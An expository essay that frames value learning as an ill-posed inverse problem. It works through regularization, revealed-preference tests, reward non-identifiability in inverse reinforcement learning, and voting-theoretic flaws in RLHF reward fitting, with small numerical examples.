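# Value learning as an ill-posed inverse problem, and what regularization implies

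## Inverse problems and the inference of values from behaviour

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person values from evidence such as their choices. It is an inverse problem, meaning that it works back from observed effects, here the person's behaviour, to their hidden causes, here the person's values. Inverse problems go wrong in a few well-understood ways, and the standard remedy, regularization, adds a criterion chosen by the analyst wherever the data leave the answer undetermined or unstable. When the task is to sharpen a blurred photograph, the choice of criterion is mostly a technical matter. In value learning, the criterion partly determines what the person is judged to care about, so its source matters a good deal.

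### Forward and inverse problems

A forward problem runs from cause to effect. In computed tomography, it is to calculate how much each X-ray beam weakens as it crosses the body, by adding up the density of the tissue along its path. The hospital has to solve the inverse problem, because it measures the weakening and needs to find the density at each point.

Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, write the general case as

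$$f = Au + \varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the quantity wanted, $A$ is the forward map that turns it into data, $\varepsilon$ is noise and $f$ is what the instruments record. The inverse problem is to get from $f$ back to $u$.

Reversing a process is usually harder than running it forward, because forward processes tend to merge distinct details. An out-of-focus lens averages neighbouring points, so the fine detail of the scene almost vanishes from the picture. To sharpen the picture, a program has to greatly amplify what remains of that detail, which amplifies the fine-grained noise by the same factor. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) work through this case in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* and find that the finest components of the error grow the most.

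### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out what makes a problem *well-posed*. A solution must exist for any data, be unique, and depend continuously on the data, so that a small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is *ill-posed*. Problems with only two unknowns can show each failure.

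Suppose two instruments are both meant to measure the sum of $x$ and $y$, and one reads 2 while the other reads 3. The equations $x+y=2$ and $x+y=3$ have no joint solution, so existence fails. The usual remedy is least squares, which finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Here it gives a sum of 2.5, which misses each reading by 0.5. The answer is still not unique, because every pair that adds up to 2.5 fits equally well. If the instruments are merely noisy, 2.5 is a sensible compromise, but if they were measuring different things, the model is wrong and 2.5 describes nothing. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) treats non-existence as the second case, misspecification, in which no setting of the model's parameters could have generated the data. Least squares returns 2.5 in both cases, and the size of the errors is the only warning that the model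 may be wrong.

Uniqueness fails when there are too few equations. The single equation $x+2y=2$ has infinitely many solutions, including (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (−2, 2). Social scientists call this observational equivalence. To get a single answer, the analyst has to add a criterion that is not in the equation, and different criteria pick different answers. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), while the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1). Minimizing squares spreads the answer over both unknowns because it penalizes one large number more than two middling ones. Minimizing absolute values tends to concentrate the answer on few unknowns and set the rest to zero. If $x$ and $y$ stood for how much a person cares about two things, the first criterion would yield someone who cares about both and the second someone indifferent to $x$, even though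 both answers fit the data equally well.

Stability is the subtlest of the three conditions. The equations $x+y=2$ and $x+1.01y=2.01$ have exactly one solution, (1, 1). Changing the second reading from 2.01 to 2.02, a shift of about half a percent, moves the solution to (0, 2). Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that $y$ equals 100 times the difference between the readings, so any error in that difference is multiplied by 100 in the answer. The two equations describe nearly parallel lines, so a slight shift in one line moves the crossing point a long way.

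Strictly speaking, this last example does satisfy Hadamard's condition because, as Bednarski and Roith point out, a linear problem with finitely many unknowns is always continuous. The example is instead *ill-conditioned*. The usual measure of this is the condition number, the ratio between the strongest and the weakest response of the equations to a change of given size in the unknowns, which is about 400 here. Instability in Hadamard's sense needs infinitely many unknowns. Bednarski and Roith's example is differentiation, such as recovering a car's speed at every moment from a record of the distance it has covered. If a ripple of fixed height $\delta$ that repeats $k$ times is added to the record, the error in the speed can reach $2\pi k\delta$. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, limiting the ripple's height does not limit the error. With real data, magnifying an error a hundredfold can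 ruin an answer just as thoroughly.

### Tikhonov regularization

Mathematicians were slow to take up such problems. According to *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025), they long overlooked ill-posed problems as physically irrelevant, although most inverse problems in practice turn out to be of this kind. Schönlieb and Shumaylov credit the best-known remedy to work by Phillips in 1962 and by the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov in 1963. The idea is to leave the ill-posed problem alone and solve a neighbouring well-posed one. Tikhonov regularization, in its simplest form, looks for the $u$ that minimizes

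$$\|Au-f\|^2+\alpha\|u\|^2 .$$

The left term is the squared misfit to the data. The right term is the squared size of the answer, here $x^2+y^2$, multiplied by a positive number $\alpha$ that the analyst chooses. Any criterion added to select or stabilize a solution is called a *regularizer*. This one pulls the answer towards zero, but the analyst can instead penalize distance from some other point, roughness, or any other sign that an answer is implausible.

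With $\alpha=0.01$, the unstable equations give (0.995, 1.000) for the reading 2.01 and (0.995, 1.005) for the reading 2.02, so both data sets now lead to about (1, 1). Minimizing the misfit alone amounts to dividing by two numbers determined by the equations, roughly 4 and 0.000025, and dividing by the smaller one causes the large swing in the solution. The penalty adds 0.01 to both numbers. This barely changes the larger one but raises the smaller one to 0.010025, so dividing by it no longer causes the swing.

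The answer is now stable, but it is wrong if the truth was (0, 2), even with a perfectly accurate reading of 2.02. The pair (0, 2) fits that reading exactly, but its squared size of 4 gives a penalty of 0.04. The pair (0.995, 1.005) misses the reading by 0.01, which adds only 0.0001, and its squared size of 2 gives a penalty of 0.02, for a total of about 0.0201. The method therefore gives the second pair, which fits slightly worse but is much smaller. Setting $\alpha$ to one millionth would give (0.04, 1.96), close to the truth, but an error of 0.01 in the reading would again move the answer almost as far as it did without the penalty.

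Schönlieb and Shumaylov state a theorem for finitely many unknowns and any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. For every positive $\alpha$, the regularized problem has exactly one solution, which varies continuously with the data, so all of Hadamard's conditions hold. By the same theorem, if the noise shrinks to zero and the analyst lowers $\alpha$ along with it at a suitable rate, the answer converges to the solution with the smallest penalty among those that fit the noise-free data.

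Only one pair of values fits the nearly parallel equations, so better measurements eventually lead to the true values and the influence of the penalty fades. Many pairs fit $x+2y=2$, and better measurements lead to (0.4, 0.8) whatever the true values are. More precise data of the same kind can cure instability but not non-uniqueness, because the regularizer still determines which of the fitting solutions is chosen.

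The penalty can also be interpreted as a belief about the answer. Bednarski and Roith derive the same formula from a *prior*, a probability distribution over candidate answers held before seeing the data. If the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, with the prior centred on zero, the most probable answer given the data is the Tikhonov answer, with $\alpha$ equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Choosing a large $\alpha$ therefore means trusting the prior more than the data.

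### Value learning in the same form

Treating value learning as an inverse problem requires specifying the hidden cause, the observed effect and the map between them. This is usually done with a *Markov decision process*, a simple model of someone who acts repeatedly in a changing situation. At each step the person is in one of several *states* and chooses one of several *actions*. *Transition probabilities* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives a number for how much the person values taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets the weight of future rewards. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

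The person's behaviour takes the form of a *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, which is the probability of each action in each state. It is an idealization, the complete record that an observer would have after watching for ever. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from state $s$ onwards. The name is unfortunate in this context, since the person's values in the ordinary sense sit in the reward function, and $V$ only adds up their consequences. From $V$ follows the worth of a single action, its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

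$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$.

None of this yet determines what the person does. For that one needs a *behavioural model*, a rule that leads from a reward function to a policy. Two are standard. An *optimal* person always takes an action with the highest $Q$. A *noisily rational* person takes better actions more often, with probabilities that grow exponentially in $Q$:

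$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q(s,b)/\lambda)}$$

This is the softmax formula, and $\lambda$ is the *temperature*. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and as the temperature falls to zero the person becomes optimal. The value function in this model becomes $V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$, a smoothed version of the highest $Q$ available.

As an example of the forward direction, suppose a person can choose between states A and B at each step, and chooses A 80% of the time, whichever state they are in. Under the softmax formula, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two $Q$ values, so a ratio of 80 to 20 at temperature 1 requires a difference of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. One reward function that produces this difference gives 1.39 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B, in both states. Expected future rewards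 are then the same after either choice, so the $Q$ values differ only by the immediate 1.39. An optimal person with this reward function would always choose A. They would do the same if the 1.39 were 0.01, but would always choose B if it were −0.01. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note this lack of smoothness in the optimal model as a reason to work with the noisy one.

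The softmax formula has more than one justification, and they imply different explanations of the 20%. In the economists' version, every action comes with a random bonus or penalty at each step, which the person sees and the observer does not, and the person picks whatever is best at the time. In the machine learning version, the person receives an extra reward for keeping their choices spread out. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions produce the same policy when their scales match, so records of states and actions cannot distinguish them. In the economists' version, each trip to B was the right choice that day. The phrase "noisily rational" suggests a third explanation, that the trips to B were mistakes.

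In the inverse problem, Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the temperature and the complete policy, and lacks only the reward function. This assumption is generous, but it usefully separates estimating the policy from inferring the reward function. If the person visits every state repeatedly, the frequencies of their actions in each state converge to the policy, so the observer can estimate it with ordinary statistics and enough data. Inferring the reward function from the policy remains difficult even when the policy is known exactly.

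The forward map takes a reward function to a policy, with the transition probabilities, discount factor and behavioural model built in. The map corresponds to $A$ in the linear examples, the reward function to $u$, and the policy to $f$. Because the map is not linear, the guarantee that finite problems are never strictly unstable no longer holds. Hadamard's conditions still apply, so the problem is well-posed only if a reward function that leads to the observed policy exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the policy does. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) formalizes uniqueness and stability for a person or machine that steers a randomly disturbed system up to a fixed end time. Neither property holds in general in that setting, but both hold under additional conditions on the system and its cost function.

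### Where the framing comes from

The question is older than its use in AI. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer who sees an optimal controller at work can recover the cost function it minimizes. Engineers could already compute the best controller once somebody had defined "best", but defining it was the hard part. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) describe how designers tried one performance index after another until the resulting controller looked good to them, which made the designer's judgement the real criterion. They then applied Kalman's question to people: if a person operating a control is performing optimally, by what standard? Their method gave inconclusive results when applied to existing mathematical models of human operators, though some trends fitted the idea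 of an optimizing operator.

Economists also treat choices as evidence of what people prefer, an approach called revealed preference. From the 1970s they extended it to decisions that unfold over time, such as a firm's demand for labour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the branch of econometrics that grew out of this work and find that it and the AI literature converged on the same softmax formula despite their separate origins.

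In AI the problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy that earns a high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy or samples of behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms, which they intended for teaching machines skills by demonstration and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimizing. The key difficulty, which they called degeneracy, is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. They proposed heuristics for choosing among these functions.

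### Why the policy is not enough

Copying the person's policy would be easier than inferring a reward function. Rawat and Rust point out that inferring a reward function also requires assuming that the person acts rationally, while copying does not. Copying may well be the better choice for a machine that only has to do what the person did in the same circumstances.

The main reason to infer a reward function is that it can still be used when circumstances change. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data provide almost no evidence of how buyers would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their purchases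 and trades under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. In AI, the purpose is more often to act on people's behalf. Google Maps inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24%.

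However, only the right reward function has that advantage. Cao and colleagues draw this lesson from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when governments change policy, so patterns estimated under the old policy stop holding. A reward function that matches someone's behaviour is enough to imitate it, but predicting what they will do in a new setting requires the reward function they actually have. For example, a driver who takes the coast road to work every morning may love the view, or she may dislike the hills inland. Both explanations fit her behaviour exactly. If the coast road closes, she has to choose between a flat route through an industrial estate and a scenic climb. A machine that inferred a love of views will choose the climb for her, even if she actually took the coast road to avoid hills.

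## Whether any reward function fits the behaviour

Hadamard's first condition, existence, requires at least one reward function that produces the observed policy. If the observer puts no limits on the reward function, the condition almost always holds, for reasons unrelated to the person. It is a real test only when the observer restricts what the person could value.

### Fits that come for free

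A reward function that gives every action in every state the same value makes all actions equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Cao and colleagues list this function among the pathological solutions. It fits the behaviour of a nurse, a burglar and a hermit equally well, because it represents all three as indifferent to what happens.

A constant reward function does not fit everyone under noisy rationality, because it predicts that the person takes every action equally often. But another recipe fits any policy that gives every action some probability. It takes the logarithm of each probability and multiplies it by the temperature:

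$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$$

With this reward function, the value function is zero in every state, so $Q$ equals the immediate reward and the softmax formula gives back the observed policy. For the person who chooses A 80% of the time, at temperature 1, the rewards are −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B, which again differ by 1.39. Cao and colleagues prove that every policy that gives each action a positive probability has more than one compatible reward function. A policy that rules out an action has none, because the softmax formula never gives a probability of zero.

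Fitting is so easy because the reward function has more unknowns than the policy. With two states and two actions, the reward function contains four numbers, while the policy has only two independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to one.

A random-number generator that prints A 80% of the time also has a policy, so the recipe gives it the same reward function as it gives the person. The recipe can fit a reward function to any pattern of choices with positive probabilities, so a fit is no evidence that the person has those values, or any values, or that the behavioural model describes the person.

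### Afriat's theorem

Economists can test whether any utility function (their counterpart of a reward function) fits a shopper's choices by assuming that consumers want more rather than less. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost no more. If she is maximizing a utility function, she must like the first basket at least as much as the second. If the second basket was strictly cheaper, she must like the first one more, because she could have bought the second and spent the change on something extra. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids any chain of such preferences that leads from a basket back to itself and includes at least one strict preference.

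Two purchases can be enough to show that no utility function that increases with both goods fits a shopper's behaviour. In the first week, coffee costs €2 a cup and tea €1, and the shopper buys four coffees and one tea for €9, when one coffee and four teas would have cost €6. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys one coffee and four teas for €9, when her first basket would have cost €6. Her first purchase implies that she prefers the basket with more coffee, but her second implies the opposite.

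Utility maximizers clearly satisfy GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967. By Afriat's theorem, finite purchase data fit some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function exactly when they satisfy GARP. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units bring no more additional satisfaction than earlier ones.) Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that constructs the utility function. Let $x_t$ be the basket bought at prices $p_t$. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\mu_t$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

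$$u_s \le u_t+\mu_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of basket $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the utility of an extra euro at the time of that purchase. The function $U(x)=\min_t\,[u_t+\mu_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)]$ then fits all the purchases. For the coffee and tea drinker, the inequalities are $u_2\le u_1-3\mu_1$ and $u_1\le u_2-3\mu_2$. Adding them gives $0\le-3(\mu_1+\mu_2)$, which is impossible when both $\mu$'s are positive.

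Purchases can contradict utility maximization only if we assume that more is better. Without that assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant utility function fits every set of purchases. Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that also assuming continuity and concavity rules out no additional finite datasets. Krishnamurthy applies the theorem to an opponent's radar, first testing whether any such utility function fits the radar's behaviour and only then estimating one. Passing the test means little, though, unless the budgets cross. Someone whose income rises every year while prices stay fixed cannot fail it, because they could not have afforded any later basket in an earlier year.

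When data fail the test, economists can measure how badly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 for data that satisfy GARP and lower for data that violate it. The relaxed test counts a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than a given fraction of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest fraction at which the contradiction disappears. Here that is two thirds, since each rejected basket cost €6 out of €9. The usual interpretation is that she wasted up to a third of her money. However, the theorem tests for a single, unchanging utility function, so she could also have failed because her wants changed, for example if she had tea-drinking guests in the second week.

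### Kalman's condition

Control theory has a similar test, which Kalman gave in answer to his own question about recovering a controller's cost. It covers linear systems with a single control. The state $x$, a list of numbers such as position and speed, changes at the rate $Fx+gc$, where $c$ is the control and $F$ and $g$ describe the system. The controller follows a fixed linear feedback rule, $c=-k^\top x$. The observer looks for a quadratic cost of the form

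$$\int_0^\infty \left(x^\top W x+c^2\right)dt$$

where $W$ sets the penalties on deviations from zero and may not reward any deviation. Under mild technical conditions, Kalman proved that a rule that stabilizes the system is optimal for some such cost exactly when

$$\left|1+k^\top(i\omega I-F)^{-1}g\right|\ge 1\quad\text{for every frequency }\omega .$$

Suppose an engineer cuts the feedback loop and sends in a wave of height 1. The expression between the bars is the difference between the wave that goes in and the wave that comes back. Kalman's condition requires this difference to be at least 1 at every frequency, which means that feedback must never make the system more sensitive to a disturbance than it would be otherwise.

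For example, suppose a pole's lean grows at a rate equal to the lean itself, and a person pushes back with $k$ times the lean. Any $k$ above 1 keeps the pole up. If the cost of leaning is $w$ times the square of the lean, the optimal rule is $k=1+\sqrt{1+w}$, which is at least 2 whenever $w$ is not negative. Someone with $k=1.5$ keeps the pole up, but the formula then requires $w=-0.75$, which would mean the person prefers the pole to lean. The observer could conclude that the person is not optimizing, or that the person minds something the formula leaves out, such as sudden movements.

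### Best fits and what they count as error

In AI, a common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, so that people care where they are and not how they got there. This can rule out a fit even in a world with two states. Suppose the person goes to A 80% of the time from A, but only 50% of the time from B. Under a state-only reward function the immediate reward is the same for both actions, so the actions differ only in where they lead:

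$$Q(s,\text{A})-Q(s,\text{B})=\gamma\,\bigl(V(\text{A})-V(\text{B})\bigr)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the current state $s$, so the odds of choosing A must be the same from both states. At temperature 1, the behaviour in A requires a difference of $\log 4$, or 1.39, while the behaviour in B requires a difference of 0, so no state-only reward function fits, whatever the discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, a state-only reward function fits the behaviour exactly when a single value function satisfies all equations of this kind.

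The person may be sensible. Someone who likes A and dislikes moving can behave this way, because in A both motives favour staying and in B they cancel out. A reward function that depends only on the state cannot represent the dislike of moving.

The usual remedy is to accept the reward function that fits best, but which one fits best depends on how the observer measures misfit. Cao and colleagues suggest solving the conflicting equations by least squares, which here gives the average of 1.39 and 0, or 0.69. A state-only reward function with that difference predicts that the person goes to A 67% of the time from either state. (Cao and colleagues then let the reward depend on the action as well, which restores an exact fit.) Maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, gives 71%, because the person is in A five sevenths of the time and so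 makes most of the recorded choices there. Minimizing the larger of the two errors in probability gives 65%.

Each measure of misfit counts a different part of the behaviour as error. The maximum likelihood fit is off by 9 percentage points in A and by 21 in B, where there are fewer choices to fit. Maximum likelihood gives little weight to what a person does in a rare emergency compared with years of routine, although the emergency may reveal more about what they care about. No measure of misfit can show whether the remaining errors are the person's mistakes or preferences that the reward function cannot express.

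### One reward function for many people

The choice of measure matters even more when the behaviour comes from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers and a program fits one reward function to all their comparisons. It typically uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax formula for two options at temperature 1:

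$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

An exact fit may not exist even if every individual is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers $x, y, z$, another $y, z, x$, and another $z, x, y$. Two thirds of them prefer $x$ to $y$, two thirds prefer $y$ to $z$, and two thirds prefer $z$ to $x$. The model would need $r(x)-r(y)$, $r(y)-r(z)$ and $r(z)-r(x)$ all to equal $\log 2$, but these differences always sum to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same pattern of pooled preferences to show that no single reward function fits. They also find that describing the answers in more detail does not necessarily help. More detail lets the reward function assign different rewards to more answers, but it also exposes more cycles that no reward function can fit. In their experiments, the total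 misfit was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

When no exact fit exists, the program ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats the others, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*. This is equivalent to a classical voting rule in which an option earns a point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common, and a separate, unrestricted reward for each option. At the best fit, slightly raising or lowering any one reward brings no improvement. For the Bradley–Terry model, this means that each option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. The predicted rate rises with the option's reward, so the rewards and the Borda counts put the options in the same order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues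 (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equality between predicted and observed win rates to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, long before RLHF.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, which lead to these predictions:

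| Comparison | Share who prefer the first colour | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two percentages add up to 140 in both columns, as the theorem requires. But the fitted rewards put red above blue, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Blue beats each of the other colours head to head, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF does not always select such an option. If nobody had asked about green, which is no one's favourite, blue would have come first. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem. Adding paraphrases of one answer to the comparisons can change the rewards of the others, so the result depends partly on which answers the developers happened to sample.

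A different measure of misfit leads to a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs measures that approximate two other rules. Copeland's rule counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins, and Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. Both would put blue first. Developers can also change the rule unintentionally, through a step that looks like removing noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace each set of conflicting judgements with the majority verdict before fitting, which turns Borda count into Copeland's rule. This changes how much a minority's preferences count.

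Borda count has the advantage of favouring options that most people find acceptable over divisive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it also ranks options by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. But comparisons do not record how much people care. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 1 unit of utility, and the other 20% prefer the grant information by 10 units. Including the information raises average utility by 1.2 units, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. They also warn that giving full weight to the strongest preferences could be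 dangerous.

Borda count at least respects unanimity, so an option that everyone prefers to another gets the higher reward. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that practical reward functions can fail to do even this. One of its examples has a single person with fully consistent preferences. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the person gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. Option $a$ has features (1, 0), option $b$ has (0, 0) and option $c$ has (−0.1, 0.1), so the person likes $a$ best, then $c$, then $b$. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that feature dominates the two comparisons involving $a$. The fitted reward then ranks $b$ above $c$, even though the person prefers $c$.

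The limit on the weights is a regularizer, and here it reverses a preference that is clear in the data. Disagreement between people can have the same effect without an explicit limit, because large rewards are penalized whichever side they favour. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree, and some small neural networks, can still violate unanimity. They show that unanimity holds for linear reward functions in an idealized setting where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the options in each pair are equally far apart.

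### Whether people have stable values to recover

So far we have assumed that each individual has a definite ranking, and the problems have come from restricting or combining rankings. Many psychologists doubt that people have such rankings. They think people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how the question is asked affects the result.

The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. In one pair of bets, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. No single ranking of bets and sums of money fits both answers, for much the same reason that no utility function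 fits the coffee and tea drinker. Random error doesn't explain the reversals well, because they mostly run in one direction. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments, repeated them with real money and better controls in 1979, and found the same effect.

The opposing view is that people have latent values, which behaviour reveals only in part. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats values as psychological facts that include how a person would judge outcomes they have never considered. The argument is based on how well people predict one another. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom. This prediction doesn't require seeing how the cousin reacts to scorpions, because the preference follows from more basic ones for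 health and bodily safety. If people made up their preferences each time, such predictions should fail much more often than they do.

The two sides rely on different kinds of cases. The bets are unfamiliar and nearly equal in value, so a small change in the question can change the answer, whereas no ordinary wording would make someone welcome a scorpion. But de Font-Reaulx defines a value by how the person would judge an outcome on encountering it, which gives a single answer only if the manner of the encounter makes no difference, and with the bets it does. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a position somewhere in between. They adopt a definition of values as abstract concepts whose interpretation depends on context, so they learn what a value means in a given domain separately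 from how much weight each person gives it.

If the constructed view is right about the bets, there is no hidden ranking that the choices and the prices both noisily reflect. An observer can still fit a reward function to the choices, the prices, or a mixture of the two. These functions will rank the bets differently, and collecting more choices and prices will not show which ranking is right.

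## Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Even if a compatible reward function exists and the observer knows the behavioural model, the temperature, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, the problem still fails Hadamard's second condition, uniqueness. The policy leaves one number undetermined for each state, and observing the person for longer does not determine these numbers.

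### The compatible set

Behaviour depends on $Q$, which adds the immediate reward of an action to the discounted value of whatever follows. A student who attends every lecture may enjoy lectures or may want the degree, and a record of attendance reflects only the sum of the two motives. Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much freedom this leaves. Take any function $v$ that gives each state a number. Then the reward function

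$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces the policy $\pi$, and $v$ turns out to be the person's value function. Every reward function that produces $\pi$ has this form. Together these functions make up the *compatible set*. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the recipe from the previous section, $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$.

One half of the proof shows that every compatible reward function has the stated form. The softmax formula is equivalent to $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and solving for the reward gives the formula above, with $V$ in place of $v$.

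To prove the other half, start with an arbitrary $v$, define the reward by the formula, and suppose for now that $v$ gives the value of future states. The discounted terms then cancel, leaving $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$. The smoothed maximum over actions is exactly $v(s)$ because the probabilities add up to one. So $v$ is self-consistent, and it remains to rule out any other value function. Cao and colleagues do this by considering the gap between the true value function and $v$. Since the gap enters only through the discounted future, its value in any state is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap across all states. The largest gap is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it cannot be positive when $\gamma$ is below 1. The same argument shows that the smallest gap cannot be negative. The true value function is therefore $v$, and the softmax formula gives back $\pi$.

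Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function contains $nk$ numbers and the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent ones, leaving $n$ undetermined. That is a share of $1/k$, or half the reward function with two actions and a tenth with ten. Cao and colleagues illustrated this with a randomly generated world of 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a program the exact policy and had it search for a reward function from six random starting points. The program reproduced the policy with errors of about one ten-thousandth but did not recover the true rewards. Switching to the economists' account of noise doesn't help, because Kang's equivalence proof implies that the same reward functions fit in both fields.

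The formula also shows that the policy determines some differences in reward. If two actions in a state have the same consequences, their future terms are equal, so the difference between their rewards is $\lambda$ times the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. For example, an observer can learn how much more someone likes tea than coffee at breakfast if the choice doesn't affect the rest of the day.

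### The two-state example

The person from the first section, who chooses A 80% of the time from either state, can now serve as a full example. The two actions are to stay and to move to the other state, the temperature is 1 as before, and the discount factor is 0.5. The theorem gives the whole compatible set in terms of two free numbers, $v(\text{A})$ and $v(\text{B})$:

$$\begin{aligned}
r(\text{A},\text{stay})&=-0.22+0.5\,v(\text{A})\\
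r(\text{A},\text{move})&=-1.61+v(\text{A})-0.5\,v(\text{B})\\
r(\text{B},\text{move})&=-0.22+v(\text{B})-0.5\,v(\text{A})\\
r(\text{B},\text{stay})&=-1.61+0.5\,v(\text{B})
\end{aligned}$$

Raising both free numbers by 1 raises all four rewards by 0.5. We can remove this constant shift by setting the reward for staying in B to zero. The other three rewards then depend only on the difference $d=v(\text{A})-v(\text{B})$. They are $1.39+0.5d$ for staying in A, $d$ for leaving A, and $1.39-0.5d$ for moving to A.

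The number $d$ is how much better off the person is in A than in B, and it can take any value, positive or negative. Three choices of $d$ give quite different people:

| | Values being in A | Values choosing A | Values the trip to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 2.77 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $d$ | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |

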